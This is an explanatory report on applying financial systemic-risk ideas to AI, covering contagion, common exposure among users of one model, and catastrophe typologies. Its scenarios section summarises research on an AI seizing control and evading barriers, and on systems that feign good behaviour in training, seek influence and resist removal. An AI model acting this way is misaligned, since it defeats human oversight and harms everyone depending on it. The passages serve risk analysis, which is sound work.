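# Whether systemic-risk ideas from finance and complex-systems research apply to advanced AI

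## What systemic risk means and how the idea reached AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. The term comes from banking, where regulators have long feared that the failure of one bank could drag down others and then the wider economy. Ecologists, engineers and epidemiologists study similar breakdowns in food webs, power grids and epidemics. In the last few years, people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea. Many products now rely on a small number of general-purpose AI models, and AI systems increasingly act on their own and interact with one another. This raises the question of whether they could fail together, or one after another, as banks have.

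It is less obvious that tools built for banks will help answer that question. Whether they will depends largely on what "systemic risk" means, and economists have never fully agreed on a definition.

### What the term means

In one of the most cited definitions, *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in single components. Kaufman and Scott say this risk shows up when most or all of the parts move together. In banking, that means failures cluster in one country or across several.

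Kaufman and Scott also found that people had been using "systemic risk" to mean three different things. The first is a big shock that hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which only one bank needs to suffer the original shock and its failure causes the next bank to fail. The third, which Kaufman and Scott call a common shock, occurs when one bank fails and investors pull their money out of banks with similar holdings before working out which ones are really in trouble. This can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing.

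The domino version is often defined as "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets", wording that Kaufman had used by 1995 and repeated in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* (1996). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, credit it to the law professor Schwarcz, but he was only quoting it in *Systemic Risk* (2008). He compared it with two other definitions to show that they differed on both the trigger and the result. In his own definition, a shock triggers either a chain of failures among markets or institutions or a chain of large losses to financial institutions. He adds that capital becomes more expensive or harder to get as a result, which ties the definition to the purpose of a financial system.

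The European Union defined systemic risk in law when it created the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the stability of the Union's financial system. Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), as revised in 2019, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. This definition focuses on how badly the disruption could affect people outside finance and doesn't mention one failure causing others.

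These differences start to matter when the term is applied outside banking. Someone who applies the domino definition to AI has to show a link along which failure travels from one system to the next, whereas the Union's definition requires showing a disruption with severe effects, however it comes about. Six years after Kaufman and Scott, the economist John Taylor reviewed the newer research in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* and found the term still "as vague and amorphous" as before.

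Systemic risk is also easy to confuse with systematic risk. The journal that published Kaufman and Scott's paper on systemic risk printed "What Is Systematic Risk?" across the top of its pages. Systematic risk is risk that many parties share through a common factor, so adding more parties does not average it away. An insurer that covers ten thousand scattered houses against fire can predict its yearly losses fairly well, because a fire in one house rarely coincides with a fire in another. If the houses all stand in the same valley and the policy covers floods, one flood can damage them all, so insuring more houses there does not make the losses more predictable.

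Schwarcz uses "systematic risk" for ordinary market downturns, which hit nearly every investor without breaking the market, and he warns regulators not to suppress them. But a shared loss can become systemic if it is large enough, or if it falls on parties who depend on each other. Thousands of firms that use the same AI model have a systematic risk from the start, but not necessarily a systemic one.

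### How one bank's failure hurts another

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns and what it owes. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May, reduces it to four entries. A bank's assets are its loans to other banks and everything else it owns, such as mortgages and company loans. Its liabilities are its customers' deposits and its borrowing from other banks. The bank's capital is its assets minus its liabilities. Capital is the owners' part of the funding, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank whose capital falls below zero is insolvent.

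Suppose Bank B has assets of 100, including a loan of 8 to Bank A, and debts of 95, which leaves it with capital of 5. If A fails and repays half of the loan, B loses 4 and survives with capital of 1. If A repays nothing, B loses 8 and owes 3 more than it owns. Bank C, which lent to B, then faces a loss on its own loan. According to Kaufman and Scott, the failures continue only if the loss exceeds the capital at every bank along the chain. A bank with little capital is therefore more likely both to fail and to pass losses on to its lenders.

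With the same numbers, a chain might stop early. B is short by only 3 on debts of 95, so if a liquidator can sell its assets for what they are worth, its lenders lose about 3 percent of what they lent, which most banks can absorb.

The American record up to 2003 was similar. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened otherwise. If creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent. At ten cents on the dollar, none would have. Kaufman and Scott also cite a simulation, based on data from early 1998, in which the largest borrower in the market for overnight loans between banks fails and its lenders lose 40 percent. Between two and six other banks then fail, together holding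 less than 1 percent of all bank assets. Kaufman and Scott concluded that there was little if any evidence of one bank's insolvency directly causing sound banks to fail.

Banks can also fail through a run. They keep only a small part of their deposits as cash, often less than 5 percent, so a bank that owns more than it owes can still run out of money if too many depositors withdraw at once. About two thousand American banks failed each year between 1930 and 1933. Researchers disagree about how many were healthy beforehand. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the period to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes most to the banks' own weaknesses.

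### 2008 and the turn to the whole system

The crisis that began in 2007 and peaked after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 made the narrow domino picture look incomplete. Haldane and May argue that losses on loans between banks weaken as they spread, for roughly the reason in the example above, since each failed bank divides its losses among several creditors. Two other channels do not weaken in this way. A failing bank sells assets quickly, which lowers their price for everyone else who holds them. Frightened banks also stop lending to each other, so the banks they used to fund have to cut back too. Either channel can hurt a bank that lent nothing to the one that failed. If that is right, Kaufman and Scott were broadly correct about unpaid loans but underestimated the risk from these other two channels.

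The United States government responded by extending deposit insurance, guaranteeing money market funds and setting up a rescue programme for the banks, while the Federal Reserve lent on a huge scale. A review published by the CFA Institute shortly afterwards listed these measures and noted that the law made American regulators responsible for the safety of individual firms, and that nobody had the job of monitoring the system as a whole.

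Microprudential regulation aims to keep each firm sound, while macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole system stable. These aims can conflict. When an asset's price drops, selling may be prudent for a single bank, but if every bank sells at once, the price collapses and all of them are worse off. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had also spread their risks, which was sensible for each one but left them with very similar portfolios.

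The two approaches also lead to different rules. A microprudential regulator might set capital requirements so that every bank has the same small chance of failing, say 0.1 percent. Haldane and May would set them according to how much a bank's failure would cost others, so a large or heavily connected bank would need more capital than a small one with the same odds of failure. They would also raise requirements in booms and lower them in recessions.

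Schwarcz describes systemic risk as a tragedy of the commons because a bank that takes a gamble keeps the profit but shares the danger with everyone. No bank therefore has enough reason to hold back unless the law requires it. This line of thought contributed to the creation of the European Systemic Risk Board, which the European Union founded after the financial crisis to oversee the financial system as a whole. The Board works mainly by collecting information and issuing warnings and recommendations. In *Perspectives on Regulating Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz criticizes the new rules for still concentrating on banks and other large institutions and largely neglecting markets.

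### From food webs to AI

Part of the theory behind the macroprudential turn came from ecology. According to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, ecologists had long believed that complexity makes an ecosystem stable, until Robert May upset this belief with a short paper in 1972. May imagined a community of many species, each of which would return to its normal numbers after a disturbance if it lived alone. He then linked the species at random, with some links helpful and others harmful.

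As May (2014) later summarized the result in *Stability and Complexity in Financial Ecosystems*, a large community of this kind is stable only if *m*α² is less than 1. Here *m* is the average number of links per species, and α is the average strength of a link relative to the strength of each species' own tendency to recover. If α is one half, the community becomes unstable once the average species has more than four links. Adding links does no visible harm until the community crosses this threshold, when it suddenly becomes unable to settle down after a shock.

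The formula applies to random networks, but real networks are not random. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) extended May's result to particular kinds of relationship and showed that predator-prey links are stabilizing, while competition and mutual benefit are destabilizing. More connections therefore do not necessarily make a network more fragile, and anyone applying the result to AI would need to know what the connections do.

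Central bankers took an interest before the crisis broke. In May 2006 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the National Academy of Sciences co-sponsored a conference where ecologists and engineers discussed how their systems fail. The ecologist Simon Levin suggested that the mathematics of epidemics might help explain bank runs if it were combined with what is known about human behaviour. According to the bank's summary, *Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* (2007), he also argued for firebreaks but warned that dividing up financial markets in the wrong way could cut off flows of money that would otherwise steady them. In *Complex systems*, published in *Nature* some months before Lehman failed, May, Levin and Sugihara (2008) argued that ecosystems and finance share common ground. Haldane and May (2011) then used simple models of connected banks to draw lessons for policy.

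By that time the term was spreading well beyond finance. *Systemic Risk*, an issue of the magazine Limn, found the term in discussions of internet security, supply chains, catastrophe insurance and critical infrastructure. The International Risk Governance Council, which advises on large-scale risks, produced guidelines for handling systemic risks of any kind.

The EU's Digital Services Act brought the term into technology law. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, such as harm to elections. The AI Act of 2024 then applied the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the same year, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh brought related ideas into the debate about AI catastrophe. She argued that many smaller disruptions could build up and end in collapse, as an alternative to the familiar picture of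 one overwhelming event.

She and two co-authors later compared the legal and financial uses of the term. Hacker and colleagues collect definitions from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science and draw four features from them. The harm is large, it is collective (more than the sum of what individuals suffer), it may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections in ways nobody can fully predict. None of the financial definitions above requires irreversibility. After a financial crisis, banks get recapitalized and markets reopen, at great cost, but people who worry about AI catastrophe often have in mind harm that no later payment could repair.

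### AI as a complex system

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, usually expensive to train, on which other people build many products. One model might power a legal research tool, a customer service line and a programming assistant. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, whereas a chatbot only answers. In this report, a fleet is a group of agents that share a model or act on one another.

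Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make the fullest attempt to describe this in terms of complexity, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. By a complex system, they mean one with many interacting parts whose combined behavior is hard to work out even when the parts are known. They argue that AI models, their training and the settings in which people use them all show the typical features of complex systems.

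One mark of a complex system is growth that does not follow a straight line. The computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, but this is weak evidence, since many simple things also grow exponentially. Kolt and colleagues make a better point about unpredictability. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task falls along a smooth, well-known curve, but it is hard to foresee which skills will come with the improvement. GPT-3, released in 2020, was mainly a larger version of earlier models, with a similar structure, yet it could perform a new task after being given a handful of examples. Kolt and colleagues compare this to water freezing at a certain temperature.

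Feedback loops are another feature of systemic risk. An algorithm that predicts house prices can move house prices, and the new prices then go into its next predictions. AI-generated text ends up on the internet and then in the training data of later models, so errors may compound from one generation to the next. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Training on AI-generated data has degraded models in some circumstances, but it was also central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

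Kolt and colleagues also discuss cascades and tail risks. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one helps to cause the next, and a tail risk is a rare outcome with very large damage. They point out that power cuts can cause internet outages, which cause more power cuts. They also imagine an AI system that controls the water supply of the data centres on which AI systems run. A fault in that system could disrupt the water supply, then the data centres, and then the AI systems that depend on them. Most of this discussion is about what could happen, though they write that such dynamics "perhaps already do" arise in AI.

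They put under the same heading the fact that a small defect in a foundation model will turn up in every product that uses it. Kaufman and Scott's distinctions help here, because this is common exposure rather than a cascade. Many parties depend on the same thing, so one fault hits them all. If a hundred products fail because they share a flawed model, no product has caused another to fail, and cutting the links between them would change nothing. In contagion, failure passes from one member of a system to another, for example when one agent feeds bad output to the next. A fleet of agents built on one model could have both problems, but the two problems call for different evidence and probably different remedies.

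### Three senses in which the ideas might apply

*Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* distinguishes borrowing another field's methods, as when researchers used network theory to study the Federal Reserve's payment system, from borrowing its insights by analogy. For AI, the question is worth splitting further, into whether the vocabulary, the predictive models and the safeguards apply.

The ideas apply as vocabulary if they help people distinguish cases they would otherwise lump together, as with common exposure and contagion above. This is the easiest test to pass, but a term can fail it by being broad enough to cover every large harm from AI. Hacker and colleagues report that other scholars have criticized the AI Act's "systemic risk" as having more to do with caution under uncertainty than with a threat to the stability of any clearly defined system.

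Predictive models require much more. A model of bank failures needs data on who has lent to whom, how much capital each bank has and how much creditors recover. Using one for AI would require finding counterparts to these quantities, measuring them and making predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Even in finance, the use of such models is contentious. The physicist Neil Johnson objected to drawing policy from models as simple as those of Haldane and May. In *Financial systems*, he asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747.

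Safeguards for banks include capital requirements, stress tests (calculations of whether a bank would survive a specified severe scenario) and extra rules for the largest institutions. These apply to AI if some counterpart would do the same job, which does not depend on having an accurate model of how AI systems fail. Regulators made banks hold capital long before anyone simulated a banking network. Conversely, regulators might have a model that describes AI failures quite well but no equivalent of capital.

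## Sorting AI catastrophes by how the damage arises

The word "systemic" is useful for AI only if some AI catastrophes fall outside it. Writers on AI risk often sort catastrophes by who or what is to blame, as Grey and Segerie (2025) do in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. They use "misuse" for people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon, and "misalignment" for AI systems pursuing goals nobody meant them to have. Their "systemic" risks emerge from how AI fits into economies and institutions, without anyone intending the result.

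This sorting helps assign responsibility, but it gives little information about how the damage spreads. Attackers who disable one power station can black out a whole region if other parts of the grid overload as they take up the load. Grey and Segerie would classify this as misuse, even though the cascade causes most of the damage. They accept that their categories overlap and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into one category. Someone who wants to know whether tools from finance might help needs to sort catastrophes by how the damage spreads instead.

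### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts existential catastrophes from AI by how the damage arises. An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently unable to recover its potential. Kasirzadeh argues that most writers on the subject imagine a decisive catastrophe, meaning one abrupt event on a huge scale. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system, far more intelligent than people, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off, and it would keep gathering resources until none were left for humans.

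In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the way individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

She describes the process in four steps borrowed from systems analysis. It starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effects then propagate to other systems that depend on the model. They are amplified if those systems build on the faulty output, or if the effects loop back to their source. Finally, there may be a transition, in which the whole system crosses a threshold and abruptly changes state, like a glass that holds under rising pressure and then shatters.

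Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust what they are told, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

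Kasirzadeh also applies this kind of analysis to the paperclip case, where the AI system is itself the perturbation, its influence spreads through the world's networks, and each gain in computing power makes the next easier. The four steps therefore do not distinguish the two types. The types differ in their source (one system or many), reach (nearly everything, or particular clusters of institutions) and speed.

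Her choice of trigger also weakens the illustration. Under the accumulative hypothesis, even a modest shock could topple an already fragile society. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion contributed.

### Objections to the accumulative view

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed that disruption can spread worldwide in weeks, but societies largely recovered, so it doesn't show that such disruption can cause the permanent damage an existential catastrophe requires.

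Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, so the model is useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, that the paperclip story leaves it out, and that better monitoring could detect warning signs. That is a good reason to start monitoring, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone can locate them, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. She proposes computer simulations as a next step.

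More recently, the philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticizes accounts like Kasirzadeh's for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow a process down, so in these accounts society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. A model of bank runs that left out deposit insurance and central banks would similarly predict far too many failures.

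Jedlička overstates this slightly. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says the capacity for self-correction shrinks as disruptions pile up. The hypothesis depends on that capacity shrinking faster than people could rebuild it, but she doesn't explain in much detail why it would. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict, so he doesn't conclude that resistance would make the future safe.

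### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues offer a more direct test that uses their four features of systemic risk as criteria: scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complex spread.

Hacker and colleagues apply these to hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. ChatGPT once wrongly connected a Norwegian man with child murder. They say this was a serious harm to him but may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain rare. They would call the harm systemic if false outputs became so common that people stopped trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court, because that harm would be collective and hard to undo.

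They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- **Single model.** Many organizations rely on one model, so the same bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation.
- **Several models.** Models fail together, for instance because developers trained them on similar data.
- **Model and platform.** A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces, as when the chatbot Grok generated non-consensual intimate images at scale on X.
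- **Model and institution.** A public body builds a model into its decisions, as when police allocate resources using predictions that reproduce old biases.

The criteria are easy to meet. Hacker and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and do not say whether a risk must meet all four. They apply the criteria to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and classify all three as systemic. The levels show where a failure is located rather than how it spreads. The several-models level includes both models that share a flaw, which is common exposure, and agents that trigger failures in one another, which is contagion.

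Two further questions help classify a catastrophe. The first is which system is said to break down, since "breakdown" means little until that system is named. The second is how much of the damage would still occur if the links between the AI systems or organizations involved were cut and everything else stayed the same. If most of it would, the cause is a single actor or a fault that many parties share, not interaction between them.

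### Five scenarios

**Takeover by one misaligned system.** In this scenario, humans lose control over infrastructure, armies and the economy. The harm would be vast, collective and permanent, so the scenario easily meets three of the criteria. The system would also exploit connections between networks. In a financial crisis, losses on a bank loan can only reach the lender, whereas an intelligent system could choose its targets and look for a way around any barrier. Cutting the links between other AI systems would do little to stop it.

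**Simultaneous failure of many automated systems.** In the blog post *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run much of business, law enforcement and the military. Some of them may have come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not necessarily remove these systems, because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and they would behave well for as long as that helped them gain it. Eventually society would become so dependent on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing at once, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

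A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures. A few systems fail, which pushes conditions further from those the others were trained on, so more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. Christiano thinks this would differ from an ordinary accident mainly because it would leave behind powerful systems that nobody could get rid of.

In this case, failures spread from one system to another, and many of the systems also share a hidden tendency to turn against their operators. Cutting the links between systems would contain the original shock but would not remove that tendency.

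In **a cascade among interacting agents**, nearly all the damage comes from the interaction. Suppose a forecasting agent overestimates demand for a drug. Purchasing agents place large orders, and the forecasting agent raises its estimate again because orders have gone up. Each agent may be doing its job correctly given the data it receives. The damage would not obviously be permanent, because people could switch the agents off and correct the orders, though with some losses. For the damage to last, the cascade would need to reach something people could neither quickly restore nor live without.

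**Gradual loss of human influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, firms that replace their workers will outcompete firms that keep them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose influence in these ways without any AI system malfunctioning or plotting to take power.

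In the milder version, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The economy might keep growing in either case, so the usual signs of a crisis might not appear.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of scenario as multi-agent and non-linear, rather than as one agent causing one defining event. But the pathway it describes is fairly linear, with capable AI causing job losses that leave people unable to pay for basic needs. This pathway hardly depends on interaction between agents, but Kulveit and colleagues' account does so more heavily, and the links that matter are between institutions and mostly existed long before AI. They argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to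 influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might have slowed them down.

**Deliberate misuse by one group.** A group might use AI to help design a pathogen. The AI would be doing what its users asked, and the disease would spread from person to person. Cutting the links between AI systems would not slow the spread, though restricting travel might. Ideas about systemic risk apply here to the population under attack, and epidemiologists already have models of how disease spreads.

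The table below applies the four criteria to all five scenarios. For scale, it uses Grey and Segerie's rough threshold for a catastrophe, which is harm to about 10 percent of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Hacker and colleagues did not rate these scenarios, and several entries are debatable.

| Scenario | System that breaks down | Large scale | Collective harm | Irreversible | Complex spread | Does interaction do the damage? |
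|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one misaligned system | Human control over infrastructure, armies and the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, one system's actions do |
| Simultaneous failure of many automated systems | Automated services and institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people cannot remove the systems | Yes | Partly, alongside a shared flaw |
| Cascade among interacting agents | The market or service the agents run | Only if it reaches essential services | Possibly | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
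| Gradual loss of human influence | Economies, states and cultures that serve people | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly, between institutions |
| Deliberate misuse by one group | The target, such as public health or a power grid | Possibly | Possibly | Deaths are; the breakdown may not be | In the target | Not between AI systems |

The agent cascade is the scenario most like financial contagion but the least clearly an existential threat, while the takeover is very clearly an existential threat but the least like contagion. "Systemic" therefore picks out different scenarios depending on whether it means "extremely severe" or "spread by interaction".

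The four levels also suit some scenarios better than others. An agent cascade belongs at the level of several models, gradual disempowerment mostly at the level of institutions, and Christiano's failure at both. A takeover or a deliberate attack may involve only one model, but Hacker and colleagues' single-model level concerns models that many organizations have adopted, and neither scenario requires such wide adoption.

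### Are systemic scenarios likelier or more neglected?

The main proponents of accumulative scenarios do not show that these are more likely than decisive ones. Kasirzadeh says there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not quantify it in their argument.

A probability for Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario would be hard to defend. The scenario combines five kinds of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of becoming severe, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If any three were enough to make society fragile, the chance would be 50 percent. The harms are also unlikely to be independent, since she argues that they reinforce each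 other. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many harms it takes to make society fragile and how strongly they are linked, and nobody has measured either.

Specific stories are also a poor guide to the likelihood of a whole category. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single story, however broad, clearly accounts for most of the probability. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

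The case that other kinds of risk have been neglected is stronger, but the claim needs narrowing. Kulveit and colleagues say that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, and they support this with examples rather than a count. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models provides some independent evidence. According to Hacker and colleagues, it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of these resemble the takeover and misuse scenarios. The code also requires companies to consider other risks, but its instructions for doing so are less definite.

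On the other hand, researchers have studied disinformation, surveillance and job losses extensively, usually under the heading of AI ethics. Kasirzadeh cites much of this work herself. Grey and Segerie's introduction to AI safety also covers systemic risks in about fourteen pages, the same as misalignment. How these harms might combine seems to have received less attention.

### If one system is capable enough

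Systemic factors may matter less if a single AI system becomes far more capable than everything around it, because it could cause a catastrophe even if society were not already fragile and no other AI systems failed. Christiano largely concedes this. His story assumes that many organizations have had time to adopt AI, and he says that if progress is fast enough, his expectations move closer to the familiar picture of a sudden takeover. The same basic problems would then play out inside one AI laboratory.

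Carl Shulman went further in the comments, arguing that a partial loss of control would not last. If people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they could no longer reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He could imagine an exception in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems, but he expected one extreme or the other.

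This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a stable condition, but it is less damaging to the study of systemic risk, because one kind of catastrophe can lead to the other. Wei Dai suggested that AI-run companies might keep merging, since AI systems could coordinate more easily than people do, until one system controlled a country's whole economy and then seized power. In that case an accumulative process would produce the single dominant system assumed in the decisive scenario. A society already weakened by smaller failures would also be less able to resist.

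Christiano accepted that the gradual phase might look brief from outside, perhaps about a year before an outright takeover. He focused on it anyway because he thought it was the last period when people could still change the outcome. Bank regulators have often learned how the financial system behaves from several years of failures, but if Christiano is right about the timing, AI regulators would not have that long.

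## Testing for common exposure when many users depend on one model

Common exposure can make parties fail together even if nothing links them directly. Testing for it requires working out how much more likely they are to fail together because of what they share.

### Five banks, five assets and one model

Haldane and May illustrate the problem with a toy example of N banks and N kinds of asset whose values move independently. Each asset has a small chance, e, of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If every bank specialises in a different asset, each fails with chance e. They all fail together only if every asset collapses, which has chance eᴺ.

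When each bank splits its money equally among all the assets, the banks are identical, so if one fails, they all do. Haldane and May put the chance of this at Nᴺ × eᴺ / N!, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The formula follows if each asset is equally likely to end up anywhere between worthless and full value. A specialised bank fails when its one asset ends below the fraction e, while a diversified bank fails when the average of its assets does, which can happen even if some of them end above e. Joint failure is therefore Nᴺ / N! times as likely as when the banks specialise.

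If five specialised banks each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If the banks diversify, that chance is about 26 times higher, at 1 in 384 million, even though each bank's own chance of failing drops to the same 1 in 384 million.

Five companies that use one AI model are worse off than either group of banks. If the model has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault bad enough to make any company that relies on it fail, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all five fail together.

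| | A given party fails | At least one of the five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five banks, each with a different asset | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five banks, each with a fifth of every asset | 1 in 384 million | 1 in 384 million | 1 in 384 million |
| Five companies using one AI model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Unlike the diversified banks, which became alike because each was spreading its own risk, the companies became alike without spreading theirs. A closer equivalent of the diversified bank would be a company that consults five models and follows the majority answer. If each model were wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases.

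The average number of failures is the same in the first and last rows, so sharing a model does not increase it. Sharing also makes it less likely that at least one user fails. It is worse only if five failures at once do more damage than five separate ones. That is usually true of banks, and it would be true of AI users if their customers normally cope with a failure by switching to a competitor that still works.

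Before 2008, banks held many of the same assets. According to Haldane and May, they had also come to depend on the same kinds of funding and to manage their risks with the same statistical models. An error in those models could therefore make many banks misjudge their risks in the same direction.

### Partial dependence

Most real cases lie between full independence and complete sharing. Bank regulators handle these cases with the single-factor model of credit risk, which draws on the work of Oldrich Vasicek and Michael Gordy. It gives each borrower a score:

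√r × F + √(1−r) × ε

F is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and ε is each borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower fails when its score drops below a threshold. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. The square roots keep the spread of scores constant, so changing r affects how much failures cluster but not their average rate.

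For a 1 percent chance of failure, the threshold is −2.33. In a state of the economy so bad that only 1 in 1,000 is worse, the shared factor F is −3.09. If r is 0.5, F contributes 0.71 × −3.09, or −2.19, to every score. A borrower then fails if its own luck is below about −0.20, which is true of 42 percent of borrowers. In the same state, about 8 percent would fail if r were 0.1, and 97 percent would fail if r were 0.9.

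The same correlation makes a system look safer in ordinary times than it is. When r is 0.5 and F is at its average of 0, only about 1 borrower in 2,000 fails, even though the long-run rate is 1 in 100. A low failure rate over a few years is therefore weak evidence that a highly correlated system is safe.

For AI, F would be the condition of a shared model, which a hidden flaw, a bad update or a new kind of attack could worsen for all its users. The private part would cover each user's instructions, tools and human checks. Banks can estimate r from long records of defaults. Nobody has a comparable record for users of AI models, so the 42 percent only illustrates how the statistical model works.

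### Why a larger fleet doesn't remove the risk

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI agents is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve. They start with the risk of a single agent and build up to that of a whole fleet. The monograph is preliminary and gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's. They chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from data, and they ask readers to treat the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts".

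One simulation uses the single-factor model to represent attacks on a fleet of customer-service agents and calculates the financial buffer each agent would need at a 99 percent safety standard. An agent on its own needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, bad luck for one mostly coincides with good luck for others, so the buffer falls to $153 per agent. If all 256 share a model, the buffer still falls, but only to $782 per agent, about five times what the independent fleet needs.

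They also prove a more general result about expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Suppose each agent's harm combines a private part, which averages 0.15, with a common shock that hits all agents at once 3 percent of the time and adds 1 to each agent's harm. The average harm is then 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18.

As the fleet grows, the harm specific to each agent averages out, so harm per agent approaches 0.15 without a shock and 1.15 with one. Out of 100 typical cases, 3 contain the shock, and all 3 fall among the worst 5. Expected shortfall, the average over those worst 5, is therefore 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75. This doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so adding agents cannot push the risk below 0.75. Nagaraj and Lee got 0.752 in a simulation of up to 2,048 agents. Without the common shock, expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the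 fleet grew.

This result follows fairly directly from the assumption that the shock hits the whole fleet. The floor would be lower if some agents used a model that the shock did not affect. In the same example, it would fall to 0.35 if only a third of the agents were exposed. The theorem shows that adding more copies of the same model doesn't help, but not that the shock is likely or large. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such quantities as the main problem they leave unsolved.

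Agents can have a common exposure even when each runs on a different model, because they may share the conditions that make them defer to each other. Suppose each agent adds to its private harm some fraction of the average harm among the others. If that fraction rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, average harm doubles from about 0.19 to 0.375, even though the agents share no model and suffer no common shock to their private harm. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that deference rises under stress, but no experiment has tested this yet. If they are right, an inventory of who uses which model would miss part of the common exposure.

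### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading users across several providers reduces common exposure only if the providers' models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards. One had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

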